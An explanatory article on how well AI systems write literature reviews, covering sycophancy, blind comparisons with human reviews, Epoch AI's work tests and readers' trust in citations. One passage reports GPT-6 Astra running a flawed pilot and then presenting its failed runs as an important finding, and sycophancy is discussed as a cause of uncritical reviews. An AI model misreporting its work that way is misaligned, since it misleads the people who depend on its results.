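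Another explanation is lack of space. The instructions in *AcademicEval* (2025), a test of long-text models, recommend 500 to 1,000 words for a whole related-work section and call for "extremely concise and short sentences" on each cited work. If such a section cites 40 papers, each gets at most 25 words on average, which is enough for the first or second row of the table on Imre. But longer reviews are not necessarily deeper. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) found that models that could take more input tended to pile up superficial summaries. In the test by Jung and colleagues, longer answers covered more facts but got more of them wrong, so they did not score better overall.

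Training chatbots to give the answers people prefer may also push them towards agreeable text, a tendency known as sycophancy. Lahlou and colleagues blame sycophancy, political correctness and a "distant reading" of the papers for the lack of a critical perspective in their AI-written reviews. *Citing Less Critically* mentions sycophancy only as a possible cause.

The most direct evidence comes from peer reviews, in which referees assess a new paper. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2024 the full texts of 1,683 conference papers, asked for strengths and weaknesses, and counted the scientific concepts in each part. GPT-4o's descriptions of weaknesses contained 59% fewer concepts than those of human referees, but its descriptions of strengths contained 16% more for the good papers of one conference.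 Human reviews contained 50% more concepts for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained 6% more.

These models had the whole paper and explicit instructions to give reasons for rejecting it, so the result can't be due to seeing only abstracts or not being asked for criticism. Sycophancy could explain it, but so could an inability to find the faults. Comparing the same model before and after training on human preferences would help separate these explanations. Counting concepts is also a rough measure, since a referee can reject a paper over one short objection.

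The last proposed cause is that users and developers never ask for criticism. *AcademicEval* uses a prompt that calls for a summary of each work's key points and doesn't mention weighing or comparing them, so a list of summaries satisfies it.

### What better prompts and full texts repair

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tools write good reviews when missing texts and poor prompts are not a problem. In the summer of 2026, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Google's NotebookLM review research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They gave each tool all 102 articles from a published human review, but not the review itself. They told the tools to write a critical synthesis, to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions, and not to claim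 a consensus that the sources did not demonstrate.

Two experts rated the texts without knowing which tool had written each one. They found them largely accurate, and one called them "fine, but quite uninsightful". NotebookLM claimed an "absolute consensus" despite the instruction. One text described the plume as warm and moist, although the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same mistake, so the sentence would pass a citation check, and the writer has to notice that some of the sources are wrong to correct it.

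The tools also had trouble telling which articles deserved more weight. In a separate task, they sorted the 102 articles into those that discuss the plume substantively and those that only mention it. All three recognized the 18 substantive articles, but GPT-5.6 Sol and NotebookLM also put more than three quarters of the 84 passing mentions in that group, and Claude put 40% there.

Claude wrote about 95 words for every article it cited and GPT-5.6 Sol about 145, several times what the *AcademicEval* instructions allow, so length was not the obstacle.

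More hopefully, the expert who had led the original review rated Claude's insight in the same experiment at 4.2 out of 5, close to the 4.3 for its accuracy, though the other expert rated its insight at 2.5. When the prompt asked for gaps in the research, Claude identified an inconsistency in the literature: some articles call the dry air the plume, and others the moist air beneath it. Claude or another tool had repeated the same confusion elsewhere. Al Kalbani and colleagues also blame their own prompt, because its rules penalized unsupported statements and none rewarded a justified interpretation. They tested no other wording and ran each tool once.

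Other attempts to improve the prompt have had mixed results. Polzak and colleagues told their models to act as Cochrane reviewers, summarize the design of each study and grade its evidence. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%, and all the models still did worse on weaker evidence. This prompt also made the models answer from their own summaries instead of the articles, so they may have missed details. Its grading scale ranks studies mainly by type, so it offers little help in judging a trial of a highly ranked type that is missing half its results.

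Feedback on a finished draft looks more promising. In *DeepSurvey-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues had 40 low-rated generated surveys revised to address the criticisms, and the ratings rose on all seven measures, including comparison and critical analysis. However, the models rated the revised surveys by the same criteria that had guided the revisions, so the surveys may have improved mostly in ways that raise those models' ratings.

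Lahlou and colleagues think that prompting can fix most of these faults, but only if the user knows the field well enough to detect them. That condition is probably too strict for faults of method, since anyone with some training in statistics can tell a model to look for comparison groups and missing data, whether the subject is school hours or fatigue. But a user who doesn't know that the Spanish plume is dry air has no reason to ask the model which of its sources are wrong about it.

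## How specialists compare AI-generated and human-written reviews

The experts who read the reviews of the Spanish plume found them accurate but uninsightful. That doesn't show whether a human author would have done better, because many human reviews are uninsightful too. Blind comparisons test this more directly, by having specialists choose between an AI-generated text and a human-written one on the same question without knowing which is which. Specialists chose the human text about three times out of four in the largest such comparison, but in another they chose the AI's answer up to 70% of the time.

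### LitReview Arena

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison, reported in *LitReview Arena*. They took their topics from more than 3,000 surveys on artificial intelligence, published between 2022 and 2025 and cited more than 50 times each. They used a model to reduce each survey to a short phrase describing its topic, then told each AI system to conduct a literature review on that topic.

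The judges were 105 people with experience of writing AI papers. They first listed their research areas, their publications and the papers they knew best, so that the researchers could give them topics they were familiar with. For each topic, a judge saw two drafts side by side in random order, and could follow the citations or search for other papers. The judge then compared the drafts on five criteria:

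- how completely they covered the literature
- how well the citations supported the claims
- how well the structure explained the relationships between approaches
- how good the suggestions for further research were
- which draft the judge would rather have as a starting point for a review

On each criterion, the judge could choose one draft, declare a tie or reject both. This produced about 3,000 judgements with five answers each.

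The nine AI systems all date from 2025. Four were agents, including GPT-5.2 and OpenAI Deep Research, and five were standalone models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge picked a winner for overall usefulness in 904 matches between AI and human drafts, and the AI systems won 208 of them, or 23%. The abstract attributes this figure to "even the strongest current systems", but the figure combines the results of all nine, so the strongest probably did better than 23%.

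Zhao and colleagues also converted the results into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, if one side's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For overall usefulness, the human drafts have a rating of 1668.8 and GPT-5.2, the best system, has 1449.1. The 219.7-point difference gives the human draft a 78% chance of winning against GPT-5.2's. The table lists the results of the same formula for the other criteria.

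| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Average of the four agents | Human draft's chance against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1787 | 1633 | 1139 | 71% |
| Claim support | 1566 | 1537 | 1128 | 54% |
| Structure | 1503 | 1322 | 1142 | 74% |
| Research suggestions | 1522 | 1273 | 1160 | 81% |
| Overall usefulness | 1669 | 1449 | 1182 | 78% |

However, the ratings don't fit the count of wins. AI drafts won 23% of their matches against human drafts. By the same formula, they should have won only 22% even if GPT-5.2 had written all of them, and less with weaker systems included. The second-best system, Sonar Deep Research, should beat a human draft 10% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 0.1% of the time. The ratings therefore probably exaggerate how far the systems are behind, perhaps because the researchers used a different scale, so the order of the systems is more reliable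 than the distances between them.

### Where the systems fell short

In the main test, eight of the nine AI systems were furthest behind the human drafts on coverage. The average agent was 649 points behind on coverage, compared with 361 on both structure and research suggestions. Most systems of 2025 still lost because they left out relevant papers, and only GPT-5.2, the best system, came close enough on coverage for other weaknesses to matter more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI systems lag most in structure and research suggestions, which is true of GPT-5.2 and of the average agent in a small pilot with biology topics, but not of the other eight systems in the main test.

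The researchers also argue that experts care more about structure than about coverage. Ranking the nine systems and the human drafts by structure gives almost the same order as ranking them by overall usefulness (a correlation of 0.99), while ranking them by coverage gives a slightly less similar order (0.90). With only ten entries, this difference depends mostly on the positions of two systems, Grok 4 and Qwen Deep Research. In both of the comparisons that the appendix describes in detail, the judge preferred the draft with the weaker structure. In one, about ways to measure the accuracy of medical image analysis, the winning draft discussed the measures one after another, but it covered more of them and explained how a bad choice of measure could harm patients.

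Two experts who judged the same pair of drafts usually agreed on which was more useful (86%) and which had better coverage (83%). They agreed less often on structure (64%), claim support (56%) and research suggestions (56%). These percentages are all multiples of 1/36, so they may come from as few as 36 comparisons. The evidence that experts prefer human drafts overall is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do.

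Structure may not be especially hard for AI either. Zhao and colleagues also used part of the data to test two systems built for research reports or surveys, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge. The human drafts still came first on every criterion. But Open Deep Research was only 80 points behind overall, which would give it a 39% chance of beating a human draft, and 12 points behind on structure, which is nearly even.

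### The unknown human drafts

Zhao and colleagues call the human drafts "expert-written" but never explain how they obtained them, although the meaning of the 23% depends on it. Since the topics came from well-cited surveys, the drafts may be those surveys or parts of them.

In that case, judges were comparing the systems' first attempts with finished, well-cited articles that had passed peer review. Some judges may also have recognized the human text, since they knew the topic and could probably have found the survey by searching for it. If researchers instead wrote the drafts for the experiment, the human texts were much more ordinary work. Being preferred almost one time in four would be impressive against a well-cited survey, but not against a colleague's quick draft.

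### Ten headache specialists

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache, in 200 to 300 words with about ten references. The specialists had an average of 22 years' experience, and each had published at least three reviews. They agreed not to use chatbots, and they knew that colleagues would judge their answers.

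In early 2025, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet answered the same questions. All three worked inside the same software, which searched the medical database PubMed, selected relevant abstracts, summarized each one and combined the summaries. A headache specialist had adjusted the instructions beforehand, for example to ask for drug doses and for original studies instead of narrative reviews.

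Each specialist then judged the four texts for each of five questions that other people had answered, for a total of 200 assessments. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, they started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They rated usefulness directly.

| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
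| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. The 95% interval for the specialists' lead in usefulness runs from just below zero to 1.6 points, so the lead could be substantial. The interval is approximate because the calculation treats the 50 ratings each author received as independent, although they come from only ten judges and ten questions.

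The judges' preferences show a clearer gap. They liked the specialist's text best in 26 of 50 cases, while choosing at random among the four texts would have given about 12. The specialists' texts had an average rank of 3.1, where 4 is best, so on average they ranked above 2.1 of the three AI texts. This means the human text ranked higher in 70% of its pairings with an AI text, not far from the 77% in *LitReview Arena*.

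The scores probably understate this preference because the judges took off a point for a mistake but couldn't add one for good judgement. In their comments, they valued such judgement highly, praising texts that helped them interpret the evidence, warned that a conclusion was premature or mentioned trials still under way. They complained that AI summaries seemed to consist of sentences "cut and pasted" from the references, and that some repeated incorrect information from poor sources. One judge objected to doses that doctors don't use, such as 120 mg of the migraine drug atogepant.

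The instructions may have held the human authors back. Lozano and colleagues asked them to avoid opinions that might be too controversial, and 300 words leave little room for weighing evidence. A longer, more opinionated text might have had a larger lead, or it might have annoyed judges who disagreed with it.

### Recognizing the human text

The headache specialists also guessed which of the four texts a colleague had written, and were right in 32 of 50 cases (64%). Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the specialists could often recognize the human text. Lozano and colleagues take the result as a sign that the texts were sometimes hard to tell apart.

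Seven of the eight judgements that cited expert opinion or judgement as a reason were correct, compared with five of the ten that cited conciseness. Other clues had little to do with quality. Some AI summaries included the incorrect label "systematic review", and one human author left a word out of "inhalation of 100% oxygen".

This weakens the blinding. Judges may prefer a text because they recognize a colleague's work, or they may assume that a person wrote the text they like best. Comparing the preferences of judges who guessed correctly with those of judges who guessed wrong would help show how much these effects matter. They can't explain every choice, though. One judge correctly identified the human text but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

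### When experts preferred the AI

OpenScholar, the retrieval system described at the start, did much better against human authors. Asai and colleagues had 16 experts with doctoral-level training compare its answers to scientific questions with answers written by other experts. According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the expert-written ones around 50% to 70% of the time. The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, but the system dates from 2024.

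The human answers averaged 424 words, compared with 1,447 and 706 for the two versions of OpenScholar, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. The study attributes the judges' preference for the AI answers mainly to their greater breadth and depth of information. Longer answers can be more helpful, so the judges weren't necessarily wrong to prefer them, but the comparison doesn't show whether the human answers were shorter because the experts knew less.

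Specialists preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones in 31% of comparisons. That is surprisingly high for a model that, according to Asai and colleagues, fabricates 78–90% of its citations. If it fabricated as many in these answers, many specialists must have chosen a text without checking its references, or have cared more about the rest of it.

Three experts also preferred LiRA's work to published, human-written computer science reviews in a comparison by Go and colleagues. LiRA ran on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. The experts compared 30 samples, each with a title, an outline and an excerpt from one section, and noted that LiRA's coverage was broader and more balanced.

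This is weaker evidence than the OpenScholar result. LiRA received the human review's reference list, so it did not have to find and choose the papers itself. The experts also judged coverage largely from an outline, which can suggest much broader coverage than the text provides. Judging excerpts may disadvantage human reviews more, because a human-written excerpt can depend on an argument that began several sections earlier, while LiRA writes each subsection separately.

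In 2024, the research organization FutureHouse reported that its agent PaperQA2 wrote more accurate articles than the existing ones on Wikipedia. Volunteers write Wikipedia articles piece by piece, so this result doesn't show how the agent would compare with a specialist reviewing the same subject.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, because OpenScholar and LiRA used models from 2024 and still did better against human-written texts than the newer systems in *LitReview Arena*. The human texts used for comparison probably explain more of it.

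| Comparison | Human text | Matches won by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: nine systems from 2025 | Expert-written drafts of unknown origin | 23% |
| Lozano and colleagues: three models, early 2025 | 200–300 words by a senior specialist | 30% |
| Asai and colleagues: ChatGPT | About 424 words by an expert | 31% |
| Asai and colleagues: OpenScholar (2024) | About 424 words by an expert | around 50–70% |

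The human authors differed in how much they knew and how hard they tried. A senior specialist who knows that colleagues will grade the text has more reason to work hard on it than a researcher answering a stranger's question for an experiment. If the drafts in *LitReview Arena* were published surveys, their authors probably worked on them for months. An AI system does about the same amount of work each time, so its share of wins depends heavily on how hard the human author worked.

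Length may have helped the AI in one study and the human authors in another. OpenScholar's answers were 1.7 to 3.4 times as long as the experts'. In the headache study, where the human authors had a 300-word limit and the judges penalized long texts, the specialists won. In *LitReview Arena*, the standalone models used an average of 8,100 tokens (word fragments) per review, enough for about 6,000 words at most. Published surveys are often longer, which would help them most on coverage, where those models were furthest behind.

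To test whether length explains OpenScholar's advantage, new judges could compare answers of similar length, with either the experts writing 700 words or OpenScholar writing 424. If the judges still preferred OpenScholar's answers, its advantage would have to come from something other than length.

The breadth of the question probably matters too. A system can answer a narrow question by finding the right passages and ordering them sensibly. A review of a whole field, which *LitReview Arena* asked for on every topic, also requires deciding how to divide up the field. But breadth can't be the whole explanation, because the headache questions were fairly narrow and the specialists still did better.

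Finally, the result depends on what the judges have to decide. The headache study shows this best, because the same judges answered several questions about the same texts. They found practically the same number of errors in Sonnet's texts as in the specialists', but they rated the specialists' texts 0.8 points higher for usefulness and ranked them first.

### The strongest current models

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of December 2026. The closest substitute is a series of tests in which Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand. A score of 100% means Epoch would accept the work from an employee.

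Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported on a further round, in which none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two newer ones in the title.

The October scores measure how many listed requirements the work satisfies, not how much of the work a model can take over. The unmet requirements may be the hardest or most important ones. For example, a review of school start times could meet nine requirements out of ten and still omit the largest trial. Hong and colleagues write that every task with a score of 65% would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

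The tasks only partly overlap with reviewing. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An earlier version of the article task, from February 2026, gave the model data to analyse and write up. The model didn't have to search a literature, choose among hundreds of papers or reconcile studies that disagree. It could therefore do well on this task and still write a poor review because its search missed much of the relevant literature.

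But a reviewer also has to decide which results matter and whether to believe them, and the tests are more informative about this kind of judgement. In October, the models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who makes the same kind of mistake will report the result of a flawed study design as a real finding.

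In the February test, Claude Opus 4.5's article looked acceptable, but its style and some of its facts were wrong. The Epoch researcher who set the task would have preferred to rewrite it from scratch. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he estimated a 5% chance that a model would complete this task by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50% around late 2028 or early 2029.

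Epoch's staff also judge the work by what they expect from each other, and another organization might judge the same article differently. Their tests show that the strongest models still fall short of one demanding group's standards, but not how often a specialist would prefer a review by Claude Fable 5.2 to one by a colleague. *LitReview Arena* could measure that by adding the newer models to its matches.

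### Choosing the right comparison

The OpenScholar result is the most relevant one for someone who wants a quick answer to a specific research question. The realistic alternative is a few hundred words from a knowledgeable colleague, and a system with retrieval can be at least as helpful. The result doesn't apply to a chatbot without retrieval, which did much worse in the same study.

The headache study is more relevant to a doctor who will act on the answer, because its questions came from clinical practice and its judges noticed problems that could affect treatment. The judges found few errors in the best model's summaries, but they had decades of experience. A less experienced doctor might not recognize a dose that nobody prescribes.

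*LitReview Arena* compared drafts by which would make the better starting point, which is the right question for a researcher beginning a review. But if the researcher is writing the review because no good one exists, there is no human draft to choose, and the options are to start from an AI-generated draft or from nothing. None of these studies compared those two options. A study could give two groups of researchers the same amount of time, one starting with an AI draft and the other with an empty page, and have specialists compare the finished reviews. The AI draft might save weeks of work, or it might lead researchers to accept its selection of papers and its division of the field without looking for alternatives.

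An editor deciding whether to publish an AI-generated review needs an absolute standard, because judges can prefer one review to another even when both are too poor to publish. *LitReview Arena* let judges reject both drafts, which could partly show whether the reviews were good enough if Zhao and colleagues reported how often this happened for each system. Epoch's tests apply an absolute standard directly, but to different work.

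## Why a reader outside the field may miss the faults

One of the headache specialists objected to the 120 mg dose, but a reader from another field would see nothing odd in it, because an exact figure followed by a citation looks like careful work.

Readers who cannot judge a claim directly rely on cues, which are easily seen features of a text that tend to accompany quality. In a literature review, the main cues are fluent prose, a tidy structure and a long reference list. If these cues have little to do with the review's faults, the reader can confidently misjudge it.

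### What each fault takes to see

The table extends the earlier list of faults and groups them by where a reader would find the evidence. All the examples except the one about the Spanish plume come from the fictitious research on school start times.

| Where the evidence is | Fault | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| On the page | Two sections contradict each other | Compare them |
| | A claim has no source | Look for the citation |
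| | The review lists studies without comparing them | Notice that no sentence relates one study to another |
| In the cited paper or its catalogue record | The reference does not exist | Search for the title |
| | The paper does not support the sentence (Dahl measured only sleep) | Read the results |
| | The review leaves out what the paper found (Imre's trial) | Read the abstract |
| | The conclusion is broader than the study | Compare it with the participants and methods |
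| In the rest of the field | Important studies are missing | Know them, or search for them |
| | The cited paper is itself wrong (the plume as moist air) | Know what better sources report |
| | The review disputes a position that the field has abandoned | Know the recent debate |

A non-specialist with enough time and access to a library can find most faults that are visible in the review itself or in the papers it cites. Faults that depend on the rest of the field are harder to find because the reader usually has no reason to look for them. But if the review mentions where each study took place, an attentive outsider might wonder why every school is in a rich suburb.

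### Cues that used to cost effort

A person who writes a clear, well-organized review with a hundred references has usually spent weeks reading, because such a text is hard to produce otherwise. Its polish is therefore indirect evidence that the writer did the reading. A language model can produce equally polished text in minutes, whether or not its search found the right papers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all reviews are sound, and that when people write them, 80% of the sound reviews and 20% of the unsound ones look polished. Out of 100 reviews, 40 sound ones and 10 unsound ones will look polished, so a polished review has an 80% chance of being sound. If models write the reviews and 95% of both kinds look polished, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any other review. A reader who trusts polish as much as before will be far too confident. Polish would still be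 some evidence of soundness if the models that write best also search best.

Polished writing has never been a perfect sign of competence. Ramos (2026) makes this point in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* about personal statements in job and university applications. Applicants who could pay for professional editing had an advantage long before chatbots, and Ramos argues that evaluators should ignore eloquence and look for verifiable facts.

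In two experiments reported in *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024), simple writing made a text seem clear to lay readers more reliably than it made the writer seem trustworthy. Americans without special expertise read short summaries of scientific papers, written either by the papers' authors or by GPT-4 (2023). GPT-4 used more everyday words, and readers found its summaries clearer in both experiments. In the first, with 274 people and five pairs of summaries, they also considered the writer of GPT-4's summaries more trustworthy. In the second, with 250 people and 20 pairs, the difference in trust was not statistically significant.

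In an early study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) compared how useful answers from four search chatbots seemed with how well their citations supported them. Thirty-four crowd workers rated the answers and then checked the citations.

| System (early 2023) | Usefulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support |
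|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |

The workers found YouChat the most useful, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. Across the four systems, usefulness and citation precision have a correlation of −0.96, but this comes from only four points, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems, especially Bing Chat, copied sentences from web pages, which made the citations accurate but often left the question unanswered, so the correlation need not mean that readers are drawn to bad citations. All four systems are long out of date, but an answer can still seem helpful to a careful reader who has not opened its sources, even when those sources support little of it.

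### Do more citations win votes?

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from the public in the spring of 2025. Users asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers then estimated how differences between the two answers related to the vote. A coefficient *β* in their statistical model corresponds to a winning chance of

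1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*))

for an answer that is one unit ahead on that feature and otherwise equal. A unit in such models is usually one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers.

| The answer has more | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.334 | 58% |
| Cited sources | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57% |

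Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and may be responding to the mere presence of a citation.

The votes are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because irrelevant citations were not randomly assigned to answers. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of both kinds, and users may have been voting for the extra content. The last two rows also cover only about 800 conversations and rely on a language model's judgment of whether each page supported the claim. Many of the irrelevant citations were near misses, such as a loosely related page or a claim that went slightly beyond its source, and a user would have had to open the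 page to notice.

Researchers seem less impressed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar platform, where researchers ask questions about the scientific literature and vote on the answers. The coefficient for citation count was 0.039, which corresponds to a 51% chance of winning, and voters preferred answers with correctly attributed citations.

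Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons and separated the effect of the number of citations from the effect of their diversity. An answer that cites ten papers once each is more diverse than one that cites two papers five times each. A typical increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a typical increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effect of citation count probably turned negative because they also accounted for how much unique content each answer had. An extra citation that adds neither a new source nor new content only makes the text harder to read. They found the same pattern in a second set of 169 comparisons, where the judges also marked answers down if the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

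The two platforms differ in their questions and sources as well as their voters, so comparing them doesn't establish that specialists see through padding and the public does not. On SciArena, both models receive the same 30 passages from real papers, so wildly irrelevant citations are probably rare. *OmniScientist* (2025) also reports the opposite result from another platform for scientific tasks, where the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on votes for literature reviews. In its example, one of the two texts had only five citations, which is too few for most reviews, so the voters may have had a good reason to prefer the other.

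### Do citations raise trust?

An experiment can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the text around it, which votes can't do. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of American adults (4,927 across all conditions) Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions about public issues such as immigration, inflation and vaccines. One randomly chosen group saw the answers without references, and another saw the same answers with reference links, some valid and others broken or invented.

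In one study, references raised both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and the researchers found no difference in effect between valid and invalid links. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among people who had never worked in a technology industry. Only three of the nine topics showed a significant effect when analyzed separately.

This study is the best evidence that the appearance of sourcing can raise trust by itself, because only the references differed between the groups. It doesn't show that participants accepted false statements, since the text was the same whether or not the links were valid. Participants who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so the references encouraged some checking. Having a degree also doesn't mean knowing the field in question. An engineering graduate is a non-specialist in vaccine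 research, and the study doesn't show how a vaccine researcher would have reacted.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4's answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

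Some participants received random citations, taken from answers to other people's questions. The paper's abstract reports that even random citations raised trust, but the results don't clearly support this. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. Random citations therefore raised trust by only about 0.13 points, which is small enough to be chance. In the one direct comparison, answers whose random citations the participant had checked scored slightly lower than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73), but this difference was not significant either.

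Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Even so, random citations reduced trust in the chatbot somewhat, whereas invalid links made no measurable difference in the experiment by Li and Aral. A reader can tell from some web addresses that a citation belongs to an unrelated question. Wrong citations in a literature review are rarely this easy to spot, because most of them lead to work on the right subject. A reader who glances at the title of Dahl's paper on school start times, for example, will be reassured.

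### Recognizing, liking and correcting a text

Research on readers of AI-generated text measures three different abilities: telling who wrote a text, judging how good it seems, and finding its errors. A reader may recognize a model's style at once and still not notice that the review omits Imre's finding. Another may notice the omission even though they like the review and think a colleague wrote it.

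Most people are poor at telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Ramos reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them, the researchers either concluded that people did no better than chance or doubted that people did better. In six, they concluded that people did better than chance. Average accuracy was 58% for texts that readers use to judge the author's competence, such as academic manuscripts and application statements. Many of these readers were professionals. Experienced surgeons, for example, correctly identified who wrote full-length manuscripts in their own specialty 54% of the time.

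The review probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, not the number of texts they judged. In one study, two assessors of applications to a physiotherapy program were right 97% and 99% of the time. But with a sample size of two, even a perfect score would have an interval from 34% to 100%, so their result can't count as better than chance, however many texts they judged.

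*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) studied both whether readers could recognize AI-written abstracts and how much they liked them. The 69 participants had a background in machine learning and read abstracts from that field. Each paper had three abstracts: the authors' original, a version of it edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small model from 2024), and one the model wrote from the full paper. Half of the participants knew which was which, and the other half had to guess.

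Participants guessed the origin of an abstract correctly in 35 of 98 cases, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They answered "written by a model" only ten times, although this was correct 33 times. One participant attributed a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem". Another thought the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in a human-written abstract had probably come from a model.

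When participants chose their favorite of the three abstracts, those who knew the authorship picked the edited version 55% of the time. Those who didn't know showed no significant preference. The label may have mattered more than the text, perhaps because people expect human content polished by a model to combine the strengths of both. Akpinar and colleagues also suggest that disclosure increases trust, since average trust was significantly above neutral for all three kinds of abstract when participants knew the authorship, and for none when they didn't. But a significant result in only one group doesn't show that trust differed between the groups.

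These results don't measure whether readers can find errors, because the participants saw the abstracts without the papers and could not tell whether an abstract misreported its paper. Being able to recognize human text doesn't always mean being able to find errors. The headache specialists picked out the human text 64% of the time, but they found almost as many mistakes in the human texts as in Claude Sonnet's.

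Comprehension tests don't measure how well readers find errors, either. In Markowitz's second experiment, readers of GPT-4's summaries did better at answering a question about the text and restating it in their own words. This helps lay readers if the summary is accurate, but if it isn't, readers who understand it will learn its mistakes.

### What specialists miss and outsiders can find

No published study seems to have given specialists and non-specialists the same faulty reviews and counted the faults each group found. The evidence that outsiders miss more is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments on trust, votes on short answers, and the reasoning behind the table of faults. There are also good reasons to doubt a simple version of the claim.

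Specialists miss faults too. Some fabricated references survive peer review, and errors about the Spanish plume have been published. Knowledge may even make some faults harder to see. A specialist who already knows that later school starts give pupils more sleep has little reason to check whether the cited paper found this, while an outsider might look it up. Specialist knowledge is also narrow, so an expert on teenage sleep may not know the research on grades.

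Non-specialists can check a good deal if they have time and open sources. The crowd workers in the 2023 study were not experts in the subjects they checked, which ranged from history to household repairs. After reading guidelines and passing a test on five answers, they judged whether web pages supported the chatbots' sentences. When three workers judged the same answer, pairs of them agreed more than 82% of the time. Rating an answer and checking its citations took about four minutes.

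Workers who check citations can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they may share a misunderstanding. Web pages are also easier to read than reports of clinical trials. A literature review is much longer than a chatbot's answer, and at five minutes per citation, checking one with 100 citations would take more than eight hours. Few readers will spend that long on a text they requested to save time, although they could check a random sample much faster.

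Readers outside the field can look for missing studies by comparing the reference list with that of a recent systematic review, or by looking up which later papers cite the main studies. But they then have to judge which of the papers they find matter, and a specialist's knowledge helps most with that. The defensible claim is only that non-specialists with just the text and a normal amount of time will miss more of the faults that require knowledge of other work in the field than specialists will.

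### An experiment that would test it

The better way to compare experts with outsiders is to have each reader judge reviews both inside and outside their own field. Comparing professors with members of the public would be simplest, but those groups also differ in education and reading habits.

1. **Readers.** The researchers recruit specialists from two distant fields, such as sleep medicine and soil ecology. Everyone reads reviews from both fields, as a specialist in one and a non-specialist in the other.
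2. **Texts.** An independent panel checks a set of reviews and corrects them. The researchers keep one sound version of each and plant a single fault in the others. They might misreport a finding, exaggerate a conclusion, invent a reference, or remove an important trial and every mention of it. An editor then smooths the text so that the change leaves no trace. No reader sees two versions of the same review.
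3. **Access.** Some readers get only the review and half an hour. Others also get the cited papers, and a third group gets a literature database and a full day.
4. **Answers.** Readers mark every sentence they believe to be wrong and explain why. They also name anything important that they think is missing.

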